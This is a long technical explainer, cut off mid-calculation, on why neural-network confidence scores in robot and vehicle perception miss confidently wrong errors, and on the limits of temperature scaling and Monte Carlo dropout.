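# Why learned uncertainty estimates miss confidently wrong perception

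## What is a confidently wrong perception error?

A confidently wrong perception error is a wrong output from a neural network that is accompanied by a high estimate of how likely it is to be right. Robots and automated vehicles increasingly depend on neural networks, which are programs fitted to large sets of examples, to turn camera images or laser scans into a list of objects, a map of surfaces or a set of distances. The planner that picks the route and the controller that works the motors and brakes act on that output, often with no other access to the scene. Because networks make mistakes, engineers attach a number to each output estimating how likely it is to be right, and they program the machine to slow down or stop when the number is low. A confidently wrong error doesn't trigger this response because its number is high.

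A delivery robot driving along a hospital corridor is programmed to brake only when its perception system reports a person less than two metres ahead. A nurse steps out of a doorway. If the system reports "person, 1.5 metres", the robot stops. If it reports "curtain", the robot drives on. Nothing is wrong with its brakes or its planner, since driving on would be the right decision if there were a curtain at the side of the corridor.

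### What the networks output

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a class such as "pedestrian" and a score between 0 and 1. Software then discards the boxes with very low scores. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) studied a detector that works on laser scans of street scenes and kept every box with a score above 0.1.

A segmenter assigns a class to every pixel. Its last layer produces one raw number z for each class it knows, and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities that add up to one:

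p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The usual confidence score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability given to any class. Since the probabilities over the known classes must add up to one, every pixel gets one of those classes, even if it shows something that belongs to none of them.

A basic depth network predicts a distance for each pixel but gives no estimate of its uncertainty. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) adds a second output, a predicted variance, which measures how far the true distance is likely to be from the predicted one. The network learns this variance without labels for it, from a training penalty that, for a pixel with error r and predicted variance v, is r²/(2v) + ½ log v. A larger v shrinks the first term but increases the second, and the sum is smallest when v equals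 r². The network therefore learns to predict a large variance for the kinds of pixels where its training errors were large. The penalty does not push the variance up for kinds of pixels where training produced no large errors.

"Confidence" therefore means a class probability for labels and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) for continuous outputs such as distance (*I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, 2021).

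### The monitor, and four ways to be wrong

A confidence-based monitor is a runtime check between the network and the planner. It compares a score g(x), derived from the network's own predictions on the input x, with a threshold τ that engineers set in advance. Under the rule in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022), a prediction is used if g(x) ≥ τ and filtered out otherwise. Filtering raises an alarm, which triggers some cautious behaviour. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors for braking when its detector has low confidence about whether something is in the way. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) adds two other responses, choosing a plan with a lower chance of failure and requesting human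 supervision.

The idea is reasonable, and some evidence supports it. According to the survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), Michelmore and colleagues found in a driving simulator that one uncertainty measure was a promising indicator of an approaching crash. But the rule applies only when the score is low, and some perception errors have scores that are not low. The four examples below show what could happen to the nurse in the corridor, using invented numbers and a threshold of 0.9.

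| Kind of error | Output for a nurse 1.5 m ahead | Number attached | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, low confidence | "Trolley" | 0.55 | Yes |
| Wrong, high confidence | "Curtain" | 0.98 | No |
| Missing | No box | None | No |
| Confident wrong distance or position | "Person", 4 m ahead | 0.97, standard deviation 0.1 m | No |

The three errors that raise no alarm are silent failures. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) uses that term for a wrong prediction with a high confidence score. A program that labels whole images can fail silently only in this way, but for a detector the term also has to cover missed objects. Yatbaz and colleagues call missed objects silent because the planner gets no explicit indication that anything is absent. Planning may then look sensible, as *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) points out for automated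 driving.

The boundaries between the four kinds of error depend partly on the type of perception model. A segmenter labels every pixel, so where a detector would miss a person, a segmenter labels the person "wall" or "floor" and attaches a probability. Kendall and Gal attribute the first death involving an assisted driving system, in May 2016, to a similar confusion, in which the perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They suggest that a high uncertainty on that output might have prevented the crash. That may be true, but only if the system had made the error with low confidence.

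Measurements can also combine different kinds of error. Yatbaz and colleagues count an object as missed when no box of a matching class lies within three metres of it, so their count includes both objects the detector missed entirely and objects whose boxes it placed badly.

### Calibration and ranking

People who work on confidence scores most often ask whether the scores are calibrated. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as follows: among all the predictions with confidence p, a fraction p is correct. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 should be right. No real network achieves this exactly, so they measure the departure from it with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort n predictions into M bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin, n_m:

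ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

If a bin holds 30 per cent of the predictions and has an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, it adds 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.85) = 0.03 to the total.

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, but a robot has to act on one prediction at a time. Suppose a vehicle's detector reports 20 objects per frame at 10 frames a second, or 720,000 detections an hour. If every detection has a confidence of 0.99 and the detector is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, about 7,200 detections an hour are wrong. A monitor that flags detections with confidence below 0.9 flags none of these errors. Raising the threshold above 0.99 doesn't help, because the monitor then flags all 720,000 detections.

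Many of these 7,200 wrong detections are likely to be repeats of the same mistake. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the network will often get the same object wrong in one frame after another. If each mistake lasted three seconds, it would fill 30 frames, and the 7,200 wrong detections would amount to 240 episodes. Those episodes would still be a concern, because three seconds gives the vehicle time to act on the error.

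The monitor needs ranking, meaning that errors should score lower than correct outputs. Jaeger and colleagues argue that calibration and ranking are independent requirements, and that a monitor which only applies a cut-off needs ranking alone. The detector in the example has perfect calibration but no ranking. A classifier that is wrong half the time, but scores every correct answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, would have the opposite problem. It would be very badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.985 would catch every error with no false alarms. Bungert and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly calibrated classifier can produce substantial numbers of silent failures.

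Studies in this literature often use two measures of how well a monitor ranks errors above correct cases. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the monitor ranks a random error as more suspicious than a random correct case, with ties counted as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The false alarm rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the share of correct cases that the monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the errors.

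They can disagree, as a variant of the invented detector shows. In this variant, 90 per cent of the detections have a confidence of 0.999 and the other 10 per cent have a confidence of 0.909, again perfectly calibrated. Average confidence is still 0.99 and about 7,200 detections an hour are still wrong, but about 6,550 of those errors are now in the low-confidence tenth. A threshold of 0.95 catches 91 per cent of the errors, and the AUROC is about 0.91, which looks good. Yet the monitor flags two objects in an average frame, nearly always wrongly, so a vehicle that braked at every alarm would hardly move. The monitor would also have to flag every detection to reach 95 per cent recall, so its FPR95 is 100 per cent.

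A real detector's confidence scores can be worse than chance at identifying frames with missed objects. When Yatbaz and colleagues used the highest score in a frame to judge whether the detector had missed an object there, the AUROC was 0.436 and the FPR95 was 95.7 per cent. They suggest this is probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and so have a higher top score.

### Two sources of uncertainty, and changed conditions

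Researchers usually divide the causes of a low score into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of what the network has learned, and more data could reduce it. Kendall and Gal illustrate the aleatoric kind with a featureless wall, which gives a depth network few cues for estimating depth. On street scenes, their segmenter showed higher aleatoric uncertainty at the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera. In one case where it failed to recognise a footpath, epistemic uncertainty rose but aleatoric uncertainty did not.

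In practice, the two types of uncertainty overlap more than their definitions suggest. *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing* lists uncertainty about a bounding box's location under both. It can come from annotators who drew the boxes inconsistently or from a model that has not learned to place them.

The distinction matters most under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training or calibration. Jaeger and colleagues separate two cases. In a covariate shift, the object belongs to a class from training but looks different, for example because the corridor is full of smoke or the nurse wears a protective suit absent from the training images. In a new-class shift, the object belongs to none of the network's classes, such as a horse walking down the corridor. An input of a kind not represented in the training data is called out-of-distribution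 (OOD).

Aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on such inputs, according to *Scalable Uncertainty for Computer Vision with Functional Variational Inference* (2020), so it cannot detect them by itself. A confidence score that reflects only input noise may stay high for the horse if the picture is sharp. Kendall and Gal note that softmax scores do not necessarily capture epistemic uncertainty either. A good ECE does not show that a score will detect such inputs, because Guo and colleagues define calibration over one distribution and assume that training, validation and test data all come from it.

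Confident errors can also occur without a distribution shift. Jaeger and colleagues include mistakes on inputs from the same distribution as the training data, where the image may lack the relevant evidence or the model may fit poorly.

### Why a safety filter inherits the error

One might hope that a later stage of the machine would catch what the monitor lets through. Many robots have a safety filter, a controller that overrides unsafe commands and otherwise leaves the planner alone. A common design uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the edge of safety. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested one on a Segway that had to stay within two metres of its starting point. With x as the position in metres, h = 2 − x. The filter requires that h never shrink faster than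 some multiple α of its current value. For a simplified robot whose speed u the software can set directly, this comes to

u ≤ α(2 − x)

The speed limit falls as the robot nears the line and is zero when it gets there.

The filter, however, has no access to x, so it computes its margin from an estimate. If the estimate is always 0.4 metres too short, the limit becomes u ≤ α(2.4 − x), and the robot comes to rest 0.4 metres past the line, although its estimated position never crosses it. Cosner and colleagues simulated this constant error, and the Segway's true position left the safe set after 3 seconds. On the real machine, which took its position from a camera system, the true position left the safe set after 6.7 seconds while the estimated position stayed inside it.

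The remedy is to give the filter an upper bound ε on the estimation error and tighten the condition to account for it. For the simplified robot, the limit becomes α(2 − estimate − ε). With ε = 0.4, the robot stops at the true line, and with that bound the real Segway stayed safe too. But if ε is set to 0.1 while the error is still 0.4, the robot stops 30 centimetres too late. An understated ε is the same kind of error as a confidently wrong distance, but it occurs one stage later in the system.

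More recent filters lose less performance to caution but keep this dependence. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) drove a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, between two obstacles. Its odometry, the running estimate of how far it had moved, underestimated the distance by up to 18 per cent, and they added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. A standard filter kept the robot safe in 7 of 10 trials, and their error-aware filter did so in all 10. Ten trials is a small sample, but simulations with a quadrotor drone also favoured the error-aware filter. The standard filter allowed unsafe runs in 0.1 per cent of 1,000 cases at a low error level and 17.7 per cent at a higher one, while the error-aware filter allowed none at either.

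In all these tests the filter had a bound that covered the error. Rober and colleagues drew the simulated errors from inside the bound, and on the robot they set it to cover both the drift and the added offset. The results show that a filter can handle a large error of known size, but not what happens when the perception system gives a small bound and its error is large. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) relates the worst-case error of a learned perception model to the density of its training data, so the bound depends on where such data exist.

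Learned planners have the same weakness, even though they don't use the formula. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025), a driving agent trained on correct perception learned to rely on it and could not handle perturbed perception.

No choice of ε helps when perception misses an object. The filter builds its conditions from its list of obstacles, so if a nurse is missing from that list, the filter has no h to keep positive for that nurse.

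## Why does a neural network give high confidence to a wrong answer?

A classifier's confidence score depends on its logits, the raw class numbers that go into softmax. Suppose the corridor robot's network has three classes and gives part of an image the logits 6 for "curtain", 1 for "person" and 0 for "trolley". Then

p(curtain) = e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹ + e⁰) = 403.4 / 407.1 = 0.991

If all three logits double, to 12, 2 and 0, the probability becomes 0.99995. The image and the order of the classes are the same, but the implied chance of error has fallen from about 1 in 110 to about 1 in 19,000.

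Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the top class's term gives a form that makes the reason easier to see:

p(top class) = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−gap_j))

Here gap_j is the amount by which the top logit exceeds the logit of class j. The confidence depends only on these gaps, so the logits −14, −19 and −20 also give 0.991, although all three are very low. If low logits for every class indicated that the image matches none of them, softmax would remove that information.

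### Training rewards larger logits

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for each training example is −log p(true class). If the object above is a curtain, the loss is 0.009, and doubling the logits cuts it to 0.00005. If it is a person, the loss is 5, and doubling the logits raises it to 10. One such mistake cancels the gain from doubling the logits on nearly 550 correct answers, so mistakes on the training images keep the logits small.

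Large networks can fit their training images almost perfectly. Guo and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that once a network classifies nearly all of them correctly, it can still reduce the loss by raising its confidence. Because few training images are still misclassified, the loss rarely penalizes the added confidence. The network does make mistakes on new images, and its logits are just as large there.

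Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer network as it trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the loss on test images got worse while the test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent, so choosing the most accurate version means choosing one with worse probabilities. Calibration error also grew with the network's depth and width. It shrank as they strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. They say they cannot claim these relationships are causal, but the way the loss is calculated makes a causal explanation plausible.

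### The label set is closed

Softmax divides all the probability among a fixed list of known classes, so an object outside that list, such as a horse in a corridor, still gets one of their labels. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) notes that in many cases a network gives an unknown object a known label with high confidence. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) shows a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, labelling a goat "cow". The detectors compared in that paper label a giraffe "cow", "sheep", "dog" or "horse".

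According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a detector either gives an unknown object a known label with a score above the threshold or fails to report it. A segmenter must label every pixel, and on a street it often labels an unknown obstacle "road". *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) measured this on 1,111 images of real road obstacles that were absent from training. With three classes to choose from, two networks labelled 60.2 and 69.4 per cent of obstacle pixels as ground that the robot could drive over. Softmax confidence was low only along the borders between classes.

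Adding a class called "background" or "other" helps only with the kinds of object in its training examples. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) distinguishes objects that appear unlabelled in the training images from objects that never appear there. The detector learns to ignore the unlabelled objects during training. Its response to objects that never appeared depends on what they resemble.

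The closed list explains why a known class gets the highest score, but not why that score is far above the others. A three-class network could assign each class a probability of one third when it sees the horse, and a monitor would then raise an alarm.

### Far from the training data, the margin grows

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the margin of a ReLU network grows without limit as the input moves away from the data. ReLU networks are very common and are built from units that output max(0, t) for an input t. The proof allows the usual convolutional, pooling and residual layers.

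Each ReLU unit either outputs zero (off) or passes its input through unchanged (on). While the same units stay on, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The on-off patterns therefore divide the input space into regions, and within each region the logit of class k is v_k·x + a_k, where the weights v_k and the constant a_k are fixed. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region cannot return to it.

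Take any input x and multiply it by a growing factor α, which moves it outward along a ray. The ray can cross only finitely many regions, so beyond some value of α it stays in the last one. From there on, the gap between classes k and j is

gap = α (v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j)

If no two classes have identical weights in that region, then for almost every x one class has the largest v·x. Its gap over every other class grows in proportion to α, so each exp(−gap) shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1. With two classes and a gap of 0.5α, confidence is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant, so confidence rises more slowly but still tends to 1.

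Hein and colleagues also show that the effect comes from the architecture. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training points, so far from the data all the logits approach zero and the class probabilities become equal. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class can prevent the effect in ReLU networks too, because that class dominates the original ones far from the data.

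Hein and colleagues note that their theorem applies only if inputs can grow without bound, whereas pixel values run from 0 to 1. A photograph of a horse in a corridor is not far from the training images in this sense, because it has the same range of brightness and much the same floor and walls. The theorem shows that nothing in a ReLU network's design makes confidence fall with distance from the data, but it doesn't by itself explain a mistake on an ordinary picture of a road.

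Their experiments are somewhat closer to practice. They scaled up images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 0.999, then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. At least 98.7 per cent of the clipped images still received confidence above 0.95, in networks trained on four different datasets. The effect was weaker on real but unrelated pictures. A network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, such as ships and frogs, had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, where an uninformed guess would have a confidence of 0.10. Confidence still distinguished the two sets to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.85.

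Hein and colleagues then retrained the network to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise its confidence. Average confidence on house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like those of CIFAR-10, average confidence stayed at 0.76. Low confidence on strange inputs did not carry over to unfamiliar objects in normal-looking pictures, which a robot is more likely to encounter.

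### Different inputs, same features

The softmax layer computes confidence from features, the list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image. Two images with the same features get the same logits and the same confidence, however different they look to a person.

Suppose every curtain in the corridor robot's training images is a tall pale shape with vertical folds, and nothing else is. The network can identify curtains by that shape alone and discard other details. A nurse in a long isolation gown, with her back to the camera, could then produce the same features as a curtain and be classified as one with 0.99 confidence. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that networks trained only to separate classes can discard much of the input, because doing so may improve their results on the training distribution. Unfamiliar inputs can then be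 mapped to the same features as familiar ones, a problem known as feature collapse.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) examines a method that replaces the softmax layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. This should prevent overconfidence on unfamiliar images, but the distance is measured between the features the network extracts, so an unfamiliar image can still receive high confidence if its features resemble those of the training data. One version trained on CIFAR-10 classified 93.6 per cent of test images correctly, but it distinguished those images from images of house numbers no better than chance (AUROC 0.498).

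They traced part of the cause to the training objective, which includes a term that falls when the features of different images line up. Their remedy is to require that the feature function f roughly preserve distances between inputs:

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

The left-hand inequality rules out collapse because it prevents different inputs from sharing the same features. The right-hand inequality stops small changes in the image from causing large changes in the features. With this constraint, the AUROC rose to 0.959. The constrained model also had a different backbone (the part of a network that computes the features), so the constraint may not account for the whole gain. A second method scored 0.876 without the constraint and 0.958 with it, which suggests that the severity of the collapse varies a lot between methods.

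### Cues that merely went with the label

A network may also rely on a shortcut, which is a cue that accompanied the right answer in training but doesn't cause it. When the cue appears without the object, or the object without the cue, the network's answer still depends on the cue, and its confidence reflects how strong the cue is.

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, looked for the cues behind MonoDepth, a network that estimates distance from a single camera image. It had trained on KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car. Two cues were plausible. A car of known size looks smaller when it is further away, and the point where it touches a flat road appears higher in the picture. The second cue gives the distance as

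Z = f · Y / y

where f is the focal length in pixels, Y the height of the camera above the road and y the number of pixels between the horizon and the contact point.

Researchers pasted cars into road images and separately varied each car's size and its point of contact with the road. Changing only the size did not change the network's distance estimate. When only the contact point moved, the network still tracked the distance, with a slight overestimate. Its estimates therefore depended on a flat road and a known camera angle, and it corrected only partly for tilt. When the researchers simulated tilt by cropping images at different heights, the depth map reflected about 71 per cent of the shift in the horizon. For a camera 1.5 metres up with a focal length of 720 pixels, one degree of tilt moves the horizon by about 13 pixels. If 29 per cent of that went uncorrected, the network would misplace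 an object 30 metres away by roughly 3 metres.

The same shortcut can make an object disappear from the depth map. Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road in an image, and the depth map showed flat road in their place. Adding a dark shadow under each made both appear, although the fridge showed up only about as tall as its lower door. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it, and the network had learned to rely on that bottom edge.

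They tested one network on one dataset and reported no confidence values. It is a reasonable guess that a predicted variance of the kind Kendall and Gal introduced would have stayed small over the fridge, because plain road is unlikely to have produced large errors in training.

*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) attributes overconfidence on changed images to networks' use of fine, high-frequency patterns as shortcuts, since a change of conditions tends to alter those patterns. Filtering them out during training, with a correction to protect accuracy on familiar images, cut one measure of calibration error by 40 per cent on a set of medical tissue images. This improvement fits the explanation, but the filter may also help for other reasons.

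### Wrong labels in the training data

Sometimes a network is confidently wrong because it has correctly learned wrong labels. For detectors, the most common labelling error is a missing box. An unlabelled pedestrian counts as background during training, so the loss penalises the detector for detecting the pedestrian.

The effect of missing labels on confidence depends on how consistently annotators miss similar objects. For a group of similar-looking pedestrians, cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probability for "pedestrian" equals the share that annotators labelled. If they missed 30 per cent at random, the network learns to output about 0.7, which reflects some uncertainty. If they missed 95 per cent, perhaps because the people were half hidden behind parked cars, it learns to output 0.05. The detector then drops the box, so the monitor has nothing to score.

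*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labels missing from four widely used datasets were mainly for small, partly hidden or densely packed objects. Annotators relabelled the datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, experts found that the original labels had missed 11.1 per cent of visible objects in the validation images.

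For KITTI the figure was 41.5 per cent, but this includes objects in regions that the original annotations marked "don't care". A stricter count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class the annotators largely agreed on. By that count, the missing boxes equalled 2.4 per cent of the original total for KITTI and 3.6 per cent for Cityscapes. Wrong class names were much rarer, with 56 on Cityscapes compared with 2,229 missing boxes.

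Large, nearby objects can lack labels too. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports errors, including unlabelled vehicles, in 32 of the 46 validation scenes of a driving dataset from Lyft. One error involved a motorcycle close to the recording car.

Testing may not reveal the problem, because test labels usually come from the same process as the training labels. If a pedestrian has no box in the test data, a detector that misses her is not penalized, and one that finds her is scored as making a false detection. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) warns that poor labels can make a network look better or worse than it is. They can also distort measured calibration, because the accuracy in each confidence bin is calculated from those labels. Wrong labels also affect depth networks, notably on glass.

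### Large pretrained backbones

Many perception systems now start from a backbone pretrained on millions or billions of images. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that pretraining reduces average overconfidence but does not eliminate shortcuts or feature collapse.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three recent image classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with three older ones. The recent models were underconfident on the standard test images from ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2 per cent against 81.8 per cent) but had a higher expected calibration error (0.094 against 0.038). On a newly collected version of the test set, calibration error fell for the recent models and rose for the older ones.

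The recent models improved under changed conditions partly because two errors offset each other. Hekler and colleagues found that a change of conditions raised confidence relative to accuracy in all the architectures, though less in the recent ones, which had started out underconfident. The pattern did not hold on four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks, whether old or recent, were better calibrated than transformers. Underconfidence also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch errors, because lowering the scores of right and wrong answers alike leaves their ranking unchanged.

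CLIP, a backbone trained to match images with their captions, is underconfident. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that its raw similarity scores give nearly equal probabilities to all classes. The scores therefore need rescaling before a threshold on them means much.

Pretraining does not remove shortcuts, and more data can strengthen them. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied the invisible traces that cameras and file compression leave in an image's pixels. These traces can correlate with the subject of a photograph. Photographs of football, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The researchers recompressed ImageNet so that each class tended to have its own compression setting, and the stronger they made this link, the more the compression interfered with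 the network's classifications. Even without this recompression, models trained on the larger edition of ImageNet were more sensitive to such traces than models trained on the smaller one, which is consistent with the slightly stronger natural correlation between traces and classes in the larger edition.

Training on randomly blurred, recoloured and greyscale copies of the images greatly reduced the sensitivity. DINOv2, a backbone trained this way without labels or captions, is among the least sensitive. Models also learn visible shortcuts. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes pairings of object and background, such as zebras with grassland, as a dominant source of misleading cues in models like CLIP.

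Feature collapse also occurs at this scale. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched large image collections for pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically (similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2 separates clearly (similarity below 0.6). Many of these pairs differ in ways that would matter to a robot, including which way an object faces, how many objects there are and whether a feature is present. Any confidence score computed from CLIP's features alone will be nearly the same for both images in a pair. *un²CLIP* (2025) retrained CLIP to keep more visual detail and improved its average results on a benchmark of 135 such pairs.

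Pretrained features may be more useful to a monitor that does not rely on the network's confidence score. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) fitted statistical models to the features of normal driving images and flagged inputs that fitted badly. Monitors using features from large pretrained backbones detected unfamiliar inputs better than those using features from ordinary ImageNet models. Such a monitor can still miss an unfamiliar object if its features are nearly the same as those of a familiar one.

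## How do temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles work, and which errors can they not see?

Temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles are widely used to get a better confidence score than the raw softmax probability. Temperature scaling rescales the output of a single network. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles produce several predictions for the same image and treat the differences between them as a sign of uncertainty. None of these methods changes the training images or labels, so a misleading cue or a consistently wrong label can affect all three.

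### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before softmax:

p(class k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 pushes the top probability towards 1. The corridor robot's logits of 6, 1 and 0 gave "curtain" a probability of 0.991. At T = 2 they give it 0.88. Changing T doesn't change the order of the classes, so the predicted label and the network's accuracy stay the same.

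Engineers choose T by running the trained network on labelled images it was not trained on and taking the value that gives the lowest average cross-entropy. Guo and colleagues found this value in about ten steps of a standard optimiser, which took a fraction of a second. Once T is set, the method adds one division per logit.

Suppose a two-class network gives every held-out image a logit gap of 5, a confidence of 0.993, but only 90 per cent of its answers are right. The loss is lowest when the confidence is 0.90. That requires a gap of log 9, about 2.2, so the temperature T is 5 / 2.2, about 2.3. The network is now perfectly calibrated on these images, but its right and wrong answers still have the same confidence.

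Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and from 5.5 to 1.9 per cent for a 152-layer network on ImageNet. Replacing T with a full matrix of weights raised the calibration error on CIFAR-100 to 25.5 per cent, because so many weights overfitted the small held-out set.

A single number is much harder to overfit, but fitting it can still fail. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the best T is unique as long as the network makes at least one mistake on the held-out images. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and fitting pushes every confidence towards 1. This could happen to a robotics team that collected a few hundred easy images in one quiet building. A simple precaution is to forbid values of T below 1.

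Mattei and Loureiro also prove that raising the temperature T makes the predicted probabilities more uncertain for every input, except where all classes are already equally likely. Correct predictions therefore lose confidence along with wrong ones.

### Does rescaling change the ranking?

With two classes, the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/T)), which increases with the gap at every temperature. Scaling therefore keeps the predictions in the same order, so the AUROC and the FPR95 do not change. At T = 2, a threshold of 0.9 flags the same predictions as a threshold of 0.988 did before scaling.

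With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change a ranking based on softmax scores. Papers sometimes state without qualification that it will not. *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) is one example.

Temperature scaling can change which of two images has the higher confidence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes. The network gives one image probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, and another image 0.38, 0.30, 0.26 and 0.06. The first image has the higher confidence, but at T = 3 its confidence is 0.296 and the second image's is 0.299. Raising T gives more weight to unlikely classes, so confidence depends less on the second most likely class and more on all the other classes together. Because of this effect, *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware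 Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) evaluates its monitor separately on raw and scaled scores.

Such swaps do little to expose confident errors. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare real monitors with an ideal one that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If a network is right 90 per cent of the time, the ideal monitor could accept 90 per cent of its predictions without error. They attribute the shortfall of real monitors to several causes, including noisy labels, a weak model and bad ranking. In their experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking. One earlier study they cite found that calibration can make a monitor worse, while another found that temperature scaling can help.

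Temperature scaling gives two images with the same logits the same confidence, whatever the temperature. If the network mistakes a nurse's gown for a curtain and produces the same logits as for a real curtain, temperature scaling cannot separate the two. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that a better monitor needs scores that rank the predictions differently, for example by using richer features or combining several models.

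### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them. Engineers normally turn it off when training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The robot passes each image through the network N times, with a different random selection of units off each time. It then averages the N outputs and measures how much they vary. For a continuous output y, such as a distance, the predicted variance is

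variance = 1/τ + (1/N) Σ_n y_n² − ((1/N) Σ_n y_n)²

The term 1/τ is a noise level that is the same for every image. The other two terms together are the variance across the N passes, which is the only part that can differ between images.

Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which keeps a range of networks compatible with the training data instead of a single best one. Each pass with dropout on then acts as a sample from that range, and the samples should differ where the data don't determine the answer. They tested this by training networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii and using them to predict values far beyond the training period. The network's prediction was absurd whether dropout was on or off during prediction, but its uncertainty was large with dropout on, while with dropout off it was confident.

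A network already trained with dropout needs no retraining for Monte Carlo dropout, but running N passes per image takes N times as much computation as running one. At 10 frames a second, 20 passes per frame means 200 passes a second. The passes for each image can run in parallel if the hardware has enough capacity.

The amount of variation between passes depends partly on the dropout rate, which engineers choose. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) object that any sensible approximation to Bayesian uncertainty must depend on the training data, and that an untuned dropout rate does not. They find it more natural to view the passes as averaging the predictions of a set of related networks.

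A small calculation shows which errors the passes can miss. Suppose a two-class network prefers "curtain" to "person" by a gap of 5, and the gap is the sum of equal contributions of 0.05 from 100 units that respond to pale vertical folds. Each pass switches off about one unit in ten and scales up the others to compensate. The standard deviation of the gap is then

√(100 × 0.05² × 0.1/0.9) ≈ 0.17

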